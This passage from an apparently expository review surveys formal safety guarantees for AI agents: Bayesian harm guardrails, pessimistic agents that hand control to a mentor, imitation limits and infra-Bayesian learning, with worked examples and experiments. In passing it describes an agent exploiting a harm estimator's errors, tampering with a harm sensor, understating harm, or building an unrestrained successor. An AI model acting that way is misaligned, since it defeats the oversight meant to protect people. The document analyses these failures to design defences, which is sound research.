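| Rule for independent data | From the theory with the highest product | About as conservative as the plausible set with small $\alpha$ |
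| Posterior average | Average over all theories | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| Cheating | True probability | Nearly no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1; usually more reward than the posterior average |

Many deaths occurred at a limit of 0.1 even with the cheating guardrail, which uses the true probabilities. The limit applies to each action separately, and 25 actions that each have a 10% risk lead to at least one explosion 93% of the time. An operator who wants a safe episode has to set a much lower limit per action.

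Raising $\alpha$ let the agent take more risks and collect more reward, up to a point. At a limit of 0.1 and a high $\alpha$, explosions ended so many episodes early that the reward began to fall. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the plausible set performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse on both deaths and reward.

With 1,024 equally likely lists, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when $\alpha$ is above 0.001. At the start of an episode, $\alpha=0.1$ keeps only ten of the lists, chosen by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

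In a separate test, the agent pulled arms at random without explosions or rejections, and the researchers counted how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For larger values of $\alpha$, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. That high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms; for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the bound was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large.

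The hidden list was always a random draw from the agent's own prior, and the computer calculated the posterior exactly. Under these conditions the posterior average is a calibrated forecast, so about 10% of the actions it rates at 10% cause harm. A cautious set therefore adds little. Its advantage should appear when the truth is unusual under the prior, a case this experiment did not test separately.

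### When none of the theories is true

If the true theory has a prior of zero, its posterior is always zero, and the proof doesn't apply. The posterior may swing between wrong theories forever, as in the fair-coin example. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. The rule for independent data then bounds the probability of harm under those theories, which may be well below the true probability.

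Suppose two theories about the warehouse have equal priors and neither is exactly right. Theory A's KL divergence from the truth is 0.01 per observation and theory B's is 0.02. All the observations come from aisles the robot already uses. In the unfamiliar loading bay, the probability of harm is 0.001 under A and 0.5 under B, and B's value is correct.

After 1,000 independent observations, the typical odds in favour of A are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to one. After 2,000, they are about 485 million to one. For any fixed $\alpha$, the guardrail will almost certainly drop B at some point and let the robot into the bay. B's posterior falls because B makes small errors about other aisles. If B had been exactly true, its posterior could not have kept falling like this.

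A weaker form of the guarantee survives when misspecification is small enough, so the online commentary *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* slightly overstates the problem in arguing that misspecification voids the guarantee entirely. Suppose some theory in the class assigns every possible event in the observation record a probability within $\varepsilon$ of its true probability. By the theorem, if $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times that theory's prior, the theory stays in the set with probability at least $1-\delta-\varepsilon$. An error of 0.001 per observation adds up to at most 0.025 over 25 observations, which is tolerable, but over 1,000 observations it can add up to 1, which leaves no guarantee.

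Another objection in the commentary is harder to answer: checking whether the class contains the truth amounts to checking whether the world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to address. A theory that predicts the record almost perfectly can still be wrong by any amount about an action nobody has tried, so the engineer needs some other reason to trust the theory's harm estimate, such as a physical model of the loading bay.

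### Harm and the record of harm

A theory that predicts the data correctly can still define harm incorrectly. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which the harm variable means that harm has occurred with one in which it means that a sensor has recorded harm. As long as the sensor works, the two theories make the same predictions, so more data cannot change the ratio of their posteriors or show which theory describes what the designers care about.

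If $\alpha$ is small enough, both theories will very probably stay in the set until the sensor first fails. If tampering with the sensor is harmful under the theory of real harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. Once the sensor has failed, its false readings are evidence against the theory of real harm, and the guardrail may drop that theory.

### What Bengio and colleagues leave open

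Bengio and colleagues list six problems that stand between their theorems and a working guardrail:

- *Overcaution.* Simple theories that fit all the data may still call harmless actions harmful, and nothing in the theorems limits how often. A mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help.
- *Computing the posterior.* Exact calculation worked for 1,024 theories. For realistic problems they suggest training a neural network to estimate posterior probabilities quickly.
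- *Finding the cautious theory.* The guardrail has to search for the worst plausible theory before every action. Approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.
- *Partial theories.* A complete theory of the world is too large to handle. They would like bounds that need only a partial account of what could go wrong, which might also remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything.
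- *Defining harm.* Someone has to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into a variable with probabilities, and people cannot label enough examples by hand.
- *Approximation errors.* A learned estimator makes mistakes, and the agent proposing the actions may learn to exploit them.

In a forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?* (2024), a co-author of the paper agrees with the expected objection that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part. The post describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" and distinguishes this from a formal proof of safety.

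*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, and adding a guardrail. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too far above their value when the system abstains. If the probability of harm is 1% with the answer and 0.1% without it, the log-odds differ by about 2.3. The guardrail compares posterior averages and does not search for the worst plausible theory.

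Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small if training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The guarantee is relative to the posterior, and they leave open whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. In the hazard example, an honest predictor that pools contexts A and B would report a risk of 0.038 for context B, where the actual risk is 0.20.

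### An agent that defers to a mentor

The suggestion to use a mentor refers to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). The agent in that paper plans pessimistically, so it needs no separate guardrail. It takes world models in order of posterior probability, from the highest down, until their total probability exceeds $\beta$, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. In the loading-bay example, $\beta=0.85$ would keep theories A and B, and $\beta=0.95$ would keep all three.

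Such an agent has little reason to explore, so a mentor, either a person or a trusted program, sometimes acts in its place. At each step the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor takes over if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

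Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward is eventually at least as high as the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, such as a fire in the warehouse. Consider a twin of the true environment that is identical until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Both models predict the same data until $E$ happens, so the ratio of their posteriors stays constant until then. By the same kind of supermartingale argument, the true environment's posterior is unlikely to fall far, so the twin's is too. With $\beta$ close enough to 1,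 the twin stays among the models the agent considers. Any action that triggers $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses another action or hands over to the mentor.

The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ before the mentor does is at most $(1-\beta)$ divided by the twin's prior. If that prior is one in a million, a 5% limit requires $\beta=0.99999995$. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, as long as a program with limited resources could detect it. But the theorem assumes that the true environment is in the class, and the agent is intractable except with very simple classes of models.

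### Learning from demonstrations

The set of plausible theories comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), where the theories are policies that a demonstrator might be following. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks for help. Suppose one plausible policy turns left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3, and another turns left with probability 0.4 and right with 0.6. The imitator then turns left with probability 0.4, turns right with probability 0.3 and asks for help with probability 0.3.

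Designers often let an agent seek reward while penalising its KL divergence from a model of trusted behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this is unreliable for an advanced agent if the model is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. The prediction averages over policies, so it gives some probability to actions that the person would never take. If a policy with 1% of the posterior takes a harmful action with certainty, the penalty for it is at most $\ln 100\approx4.6$, which a large enough reward can outweigh. If the model instead used the lowest probability among plausible policies, any action that one of them ruled out would have probability zero.

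Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the problem matters in practice, although the systems of the time were too weak to show exactly the failure they predicted. They propose replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

### Asking for help without a posterior

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out a weakness in performance guarantees like Cohen and Hutter's. These guarantees compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current situation. An agent that has already irreparably damaged itself therefore counts as successful, because the mentor could do no better from there.

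Plaut and colleagues instead compare the total rewards of an agent and a mentor who start in the same state and then follow separate trajectories. To show why help is necessary, they describe a problem with two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward. No algorithm can tell which is which without further information.

Their agent asks a mentor for help when the distance from its current state to every state it has seen is large, so it needs no posterior. They assume that knowledge carries over between nearby states and becomes less reliable with distance. Under standard conditions from online learning, the agent's average loss per step compared with the mentor shrinks to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. Both results hold even with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes.

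The average loss per step can shrink extremely slowly. With $n$ dimensions, the bound on total loss over $T$ steps grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound on the average loss therefore takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about four million times as many in ten.

The method now depends on an assumption about the distance, where before it depended on one about the list of theories. If the robot's measurements do not register oil on the floor, it cannot tell an oily aisle from a dry one and has no reason to ask.

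### Fear of the unprecedented

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the pessimistic agent. Its agent maximises reward averaged over the posterior. The true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and could lose a lot. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below. With $L=999$, a 0.2% chance of receiving $-L$ forever is enough to trigger this.

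The prior covers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. For any event that a short program can detect, some environments switch to $-L$ forever as soon as the event occurs. If the shortest program that detects the event has $K$ bits, and $L\ge2^{K+C}$ for a certain constant $C$, the agent's own policy never triggers the event before a mentor has done so.

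Ebtekar and Cohen assume that the true environment is in the mixture, but their safety proof never uses this. It holds for any history of actions and observations, whatever produced it. Only the performance results depend on the true environment's prior weight $w$. The expected number of times the mentor has to step in for safety is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac1w .$$

If the mixture leaves out the true environment, $w$ is zero and the bound is infinite, so the mentor may have to keep intervening. Without realizability, this agent may perform worse, but the safety theorem still holds.

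The agent is not computable, so any real version would only approximate it. It also avoids good surprises, including results better than any mentor could achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor that lacks its restraint and that a mentor who later takes over may be unable to stop.

The protection also weakens as precedents accumulate. If $L$ is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, the theorem allows the agent to trigger that event once it has happened 36 times. In the hazard example, the log already contains many cases of harm in context B, so an agent that avoids only new kinds of events has no special reason to avoid another.

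## Replacing the single posterior with sets of probabilities

The guarantee for Bengio and colleagues' guardrail assumes that the true theory is among those the guardrail considers, but an agent on real hardware is smaller than its world and cannot store a complete description of it. Some researchers therefore reject the single prior over complete descriptions. They instead define a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions, which can describe one aspect of the environment and leave the rest unspecified.

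### An agent smaller than its world

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, argues that no agent can use a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has. The real world includes the agent's own hardware, and often other agents that are at least as complex, so the agent cannot use an exact hypothesis about it. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Vanessa Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

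Gelb illustrates the problem with an agent that watches a series of coin flips. The agent assumes that the flips are independent and the coin has a fixed, unknown bias, and it starts from a flat prior. The actual series is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but that side never comes up in the next run, which is twice as long. After 1,023 flips, the agent's 95% credible interval for the chance of heads is about 0.31 to 0.36. After 2,047 flips, it is about 0.65 to 0.69.

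A wrong model class is not always this harmful. If heads and tails alternate, the agent's estimate settles at 1/2, which Gelb considers a reasonable approximation.

A reader of Gelb's post objected that an agent can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true without being able to compute its predictions. Suppose an unknown function returns the size of either the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other or the largest group in which no two points are connected. Both are hard to compute in general, but one query about a fully connected network shows which function it is. Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived. It seems very unlikely that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

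### Credal sets and maximin choice

Suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that no single probability distribution can justify both choices for someone who maximises expected winnings. The first choice requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse.

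A set of distributions can justify both. In every member of the set, red has probability 1/3, while blue can have any probability from 0 to 2/3. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a credal set. Researchers usually require it to be closed and convex, so that it includes its boundary and all mixtures of its members. The lower expectation of a payoff $f$ is its worst average over the set $\mathcal{P}$:

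$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\mathcal{P}}[f]=\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_p[f].$$

If a winning bet pays 1, the lower expectation is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue. It is 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". The maximin rule picks the option with the highest lower expectation, so it picks red and "blue or yellow", which are the popular choices. A robust MDP applies the same rule to sets of transition probabilities.

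Peter Walley's 1991 theory of lower expectations became a standard foundation of the field. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had shown in 1989 which preferences lead to the maximin rule. Ordinary expected utility theory requires that mixing two options with the same third prospect never changes which is better. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third prospect has a constant payoff. In the urn, adding a win on yellow to both the red bet and the blue bet reverses the preference, because blue and yellow together have a known probability.

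A more demanding rule prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* describes how the two rules can share one set of priors, with unanimous judgements counting as objectively rational and maximin choices as subjectively rational. Under the unanimous rule, neither the red bet nor the blue bet is better, so an agent that has to act needs something like maximin to choose between them.

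The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes Levi's view that a precise probability may be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence. His case for sets did not depend on the agent's limited computing power, since even an agent with unlimited time to think would not know how many of the marbles are blue.

Gelb shows how maximin can protect an agent from an opponent it cannot model. Two yes-or-no questions each have the answer "yes" with probability 1/2. An opponent called Omega, which can predict both the truth and the agent's answers, picks one question and offers a bet on it that pays \$1.10 for a correct answer and costs \$1 for a wrong one. A Bayesian agent who assumes that its own answer has no influence on the truth expects to gain five cents and accepts. But Omega picks a question the agent will get wrong whenever there is one,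 which is three times out of four, so the agent loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. A maximin agent can use a credal set that includes every way Omega's choice might depend on the answers. The lower expectation of any bet is then negative, so the agent declines.

Declining can also be a mistake. Suppose someone offers two bets in turn on one toss of a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the opposite. Each bet has a lower expectation of −10, but together they pay 5 for certain. An agent that applies maximin to one bet at a time refuses both, while an agent that applies it to its whole plan accepts both. The philosopher Adam Elga used this example to argue against imprecise probabilities, and later acknowledged that some decision rules avoid the problem.

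### Updating without abandoning the plan

A plan is useful only if the agent still wants to follow it when new information arrives. The standard way to update a credal set is to condition each member on the evidence separately, but an agent that does this may no longer want to follow its original plan.

An agent that starts out too uncertain may also learn nothing. If a hypothesis can have any probability from 0 to 1, inconclusive evidence leaves that range unchanged, a problem known as belief inertia. A slightly narrower starting range avoids this. If the range is 0.01 to 0.99, evidence that is 1,000 times more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false raises the lower end to 0.91.

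Evidence can make a precise probability imprecise, which philosophers call dilation. In an example by Roger White, someone writes a claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. The agent knows nothing about whether the claim is true, and paint hides which side is heads. Before the flip, heads has probability 1/2. If the coin lands with the claim showing, it has landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so heads can now have any probability from 0 to 1. The same happens if the negation shows. An agent holding a ticket that pays 1 on heads would refuse to sell it for 0.4 before the flip, but would sell it at that price afterwards, whichever statement it saw.

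Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making that avoids such reversals. Alexander Appel (Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy published its foundations in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In their main example, an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in, meaning that it assigns them no probabilities and considers the worst case. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin shows tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

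| Plan | Average in COPY | Average in REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent should plan to always say "tails", since no other deterministic plan guarantees more than 0.25. Suppose the coin then shows heads. An agent that conditions each environment separately finds that either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so it no longer has a reason to prefer "tails". If saying "heads" earned 0.1 instead of 0 in REVERSE HEADS, this agent would break its plan and say "heads" for a guaranteed 0.1, even though the original plan would still be the best one at the outset.

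The agent has ignored the value of the tails branch, which did not happen. Had the coin shown tails, saying "tails" would have earned 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. Each branch has probability 1/2, so the tails branch contributes 0.5 to the plan's average in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent includes these amounts when it chooses after seeing heads, saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", as in the table, so the agent says "tails".

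Infra-Bayesianism stores the extra information in an affine measure. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write it as a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda$ is a scale and $b$ is an offset. It gives a reward function $f$ the value

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b .$$

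The agent's belief is a set of these pairs, and the lower expectation is the smallest value that any pair gives. Let $L$ equal 1 on histories that agree with a new observation and 0 on all others. The update is

$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \longmapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)f]\big).$$

The update restricts the first part to the branch that happened and adds the value of the other branches to the offset. In the coin example, both scales fall from 1 to 0.5, and the offsets become 0.5 and 0.25. If one environment had made the observation much less likely, its scale would have fallen further, and the agent's next choice would have less effect on the value in that environment. A final rescaling gives a constant reward of 0 the value 0 and a constant reward of 1 the value 1, without changing which plan is best.

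The update keeps plans consistent because the two parts always add up to the plan's original value. Before rescaling, the agent therefore ranks its remaining options exactly as it did at the start. With only one pair in the set, the offset is the same for every remaining option, so it cancels out and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

The same calculation resolves the case of White's coin. Let $x$ be the probability that the claim is true. After the claim shows, keeping the ticket is worth $x/2$ from the branch that happened plus $(1-x)/2$ from the branch that did not, which adds up to 1/2 for any $x$. Selling it for 0.4 is worth $0.2+(1-x)/2$, which can be as low as 0.2 when $x=1$, so the agent keeps the ticket, as it planned.

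This consistency requires the agent to know what it would have done in the branches that did not happen and what reward it would have received there. An ordinary posterior does not depend on either of these. If the designers later change the reward function, the agent cannot simply reuse its old offsets.

### Which uncertainties get probabilities

An infra-Bayesian agent can average over some of its uncertainty and assume the worst about the rest. Aryal and colleagues describe two ways to combine hypotheses that are sets. A classical mixture gives each hypothesis a probability and averages their values. A Knightian mixture merges the sets without weights, so the worst member determines the value.

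The choice between a classical and a Knightian mixture can change what the agent does. Suppose the warehouse robot includes a hypothesis under which a meteor destroys the building whatever the robot does. If a classical mixture gives this hypothesis a 5% weight, it contributes the same amount to every plan's value and does not affect the choice of route. In a Knightian mixture, every plan's lower expectation is its value under the meteor hypothesis, which is the same for all plans, so the robot has no reason to prefer one.

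### Regret against a guaranteed value

An agent that updates consistently may still learn nothing useful. In 2023, the forum post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* called the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners "pretty weak". *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) then proved bounds for problems without states and suggested extending them to reinforcement learning. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) made that extension.

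In their framework, the agent picks an action $a$ in each round, sees an outcome $o$ and earns a known reward $r(a,o)$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis $M$ gives each action a convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over outcomes. The environment may use any distribution in the set, and may use a different one in every round depending on what has happened so far. An action's guaranteed value under $M$ is

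$$f^M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}[r(a,o)] .$$

Over $T$ rounds, the agent's regret is the largest possible shortfall from the best guaranteed value, across all environments $\theta$ that are consistent with $M$:

$$\max_{\theta\ \text{consistent with}\ M}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a_t,o_t)\Big]\Big).$$

When the warehouse robot's jams depend on an unrecorded battery level, no fixed triple of probabilities is correct for the short route. But the hypothesis "the short route delivers with probability at least 0.4 on every trip" may well be true, even though it doesn't specify how often the robot jams or why. If it is true and each delivery earns 1, the short route guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per trip, so a robot with low regret will average at least about 0.4 in the long run. When several hypotheses are true, the robot's long-run average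 has to be at least about the highest value that any of them guarantees.

Appel and Kosoy weaken realizability but do not remove it. Some hypothesis on the list must still be true in every round, though it may be only a partial description. If the delivery probability falls to 0.1 whenever the battery is low, and the record of past trips makes this foreseeable, the hypothesis that it is at least 0.4 is false even if the average is higher. The designer could add the hypothesis that it is at least 0.1, which is true but guarantees less than the long route's 0.3.

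They measure regret against the guaranteed value because, for some robust MDPs, any algorithm's regret against a more ambitious target, the best action in hindsight, grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

### Learning through a prediction market

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm needs a forecast of what each action will lead to. When the numbers of hypotheses and outcomes are finite, it can get one from a simulated prediction market:

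1. Treat each hypothesis as a bettor and give it some starting wealth.
2. Set the forecast for each action so that the bettors' total wealth will stay the same whatever the outcome.
3. Choose actions at random, with probabilities that keep regret low under every hypothesis that nearly agrees with the forecast. Hypotheses that disagree with it will face a test when the outcome arrives.
4. Observe the outcome, settle the bets and start again.

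A bettor whose hypothesis is true reliably profits whenever the forecast falls outside that hypothesis's set. No bettor can own more than the total wealth, so the forecast cannot stay far outside the set for long. With a million hypotheses and 95% confidence, the forecast's total error over any number of rounds is at most 17.5, where each round's error is a squared distance between distributions and is at most 1.

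A forecast can stay inside a true hypothesis's set and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an action, and the action actually earns 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is compatible with the hypothesis but too optimistic. The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever forecasts overstate the reward. At 95% confidence, this limits the total overestimate over $T$ rounds to about $4.1\sqrt T$, or about 0.04 per round after 10,000 rounds.

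For robust MDPs with a finite table of states and actions, Appel and Kosoy use a specialised version of this method and treat each episode as one round. The regret is then of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3AT},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew with $T^{2/3}$ instead of $T^{1/2}$. The new bound also assumes that some permitted environment keeps the expected total reward per episode at or below 1, whatever the agent does.

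With 20 states, two actions and episodes of ten steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret per episode falls below 1 only after 1.6 million episodes. Until then it is uninformative, because the guaranteed value of an episode cannot exceed 1.

A more serious limitation is that Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. They leave open whether any algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ in time polynomial in the size of the problem. An efficient method exists for agents that can observe which distribution the environment chose, but Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural for the problems they have in mind.

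Coarser hypotheses might reduce the computation. According to Gelb's overview *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an agent can merge many detailed states into a few and use credal sets for the transitions between them. The agent then ignores the detailed dynamics but keeps a performance guarantee for the full problem. The robot could merge all battery levels into one state, but this would lower its guaranteed value.

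Low regret also doesn't guarantee safe exploration, since the agent may still try a harmful action to learn about it. Each episode is assumed to start afresh, which rules out permanent damage.

### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. It stores only the corners of its set of affine measures, because the worst case always occurs at a corner and updating never creates new ones. With a single affine measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

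Their main safety test uses a slot machine with two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The reported regrets imply that this chance is 1% per pull and that each run lasts 100 pulls. The agent should therefore choose the arm that pays less often in a risky world.

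The Bayesian agent assigns a probability to being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about it. Both agents use the same ordinary prior over which arm gives more reward. Greedy agents always take the action that currently looks best. Thompson sampling is another name for posterior sampling.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
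|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

In a risky world, each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to expected regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once. The greedy Bayesian agent with the wrong prior typically pulled it more than 60 times. Its results look like those of an agent that pulls the arm until the first catastrophe and then stops. Such an agent would suffer a catastrophe in 63% of runs, close to the 65% that Aryal and colleagues report.

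The infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret in the mostly safe worlds. Each wrong pull in a safe world adds 0.4 to the regret, so a median regret of 39.6 means it pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. Because it avoided the better arm, it never collected the evidence that might have shown that arm to be harmless.

Both agents' hypotheses included the true world, so the experiment tests a badly wrong prior rather than a model class that omits the truth. A more cautious prior would also have solved the problem. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm has the higher reward will avoid that arm if it assigns a risky world a probability above 4%, because the expected loss from the trap then outweighs the extra reward. With a prior probability of 10%, it would have been about as safe as the infra-Bayesian agent and would have given up about as much reward in safe worlds.

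Testing a wrong model class would require a danger that neither agent's model class includes. If the trap had been on the worse-paying arm, the infra-Bayesian agent would have preferred that arm, and its chance of a catastrophe over 99 pulls would have been about 63%.

In another experiment, the environment can change the reward probabilities at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It does so even if the first arm keeps giving higher rewards, because an adversary could be using them to lure the agent into switching. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are certain of one extreme case, and acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. They leave continuous states, large sets of hypotheses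 and multi-step decisions to future work, and say that their regret bounds still grow linearly with time.

### Choosing the set

Aryal and colleagues specified the ranges 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8 as part of their problem. An engineer with a real machine has to choose such ranges, and critics of infra-Bayesianism object that this is as much a modelling judgement as choosing a prior. If the set leaves out the real danger, its worst case is not the real worst case, and if it includes every imaginable danger, no action has a useful guarantee. The hypotheses may also need an impractical amount of detail to yield useful guarantees.

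Defenders accept that the choice is a judgement but argue that it requires less knowledge of the environment. A single prior over complete models has to include an exact description of the environment, while an infra-Bayesian agent needs only one true statement that it can exploit. It can consider many partial hypotheses, some bold and some cautious, and learn which ones hold. The designer doesn't have to decide in advance how bad the worst case is, as long as one of the more cautious hypotheses is true.

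This reply is convincing when engineers have reason to trust a partial description, such as a physical limit on how far a robot can slide. It does not help with a danger that the recorded data do not show. If nobody records the contexts in the hazard example and they arrive independently, the pooled rate of 0.038 makes the hypothesis "harm has a probability of at most 0.05" true by Appel and Kosoy's definition. An agent that relies on that hypothesis would use the action in context B as well, despite the much higher risk there.
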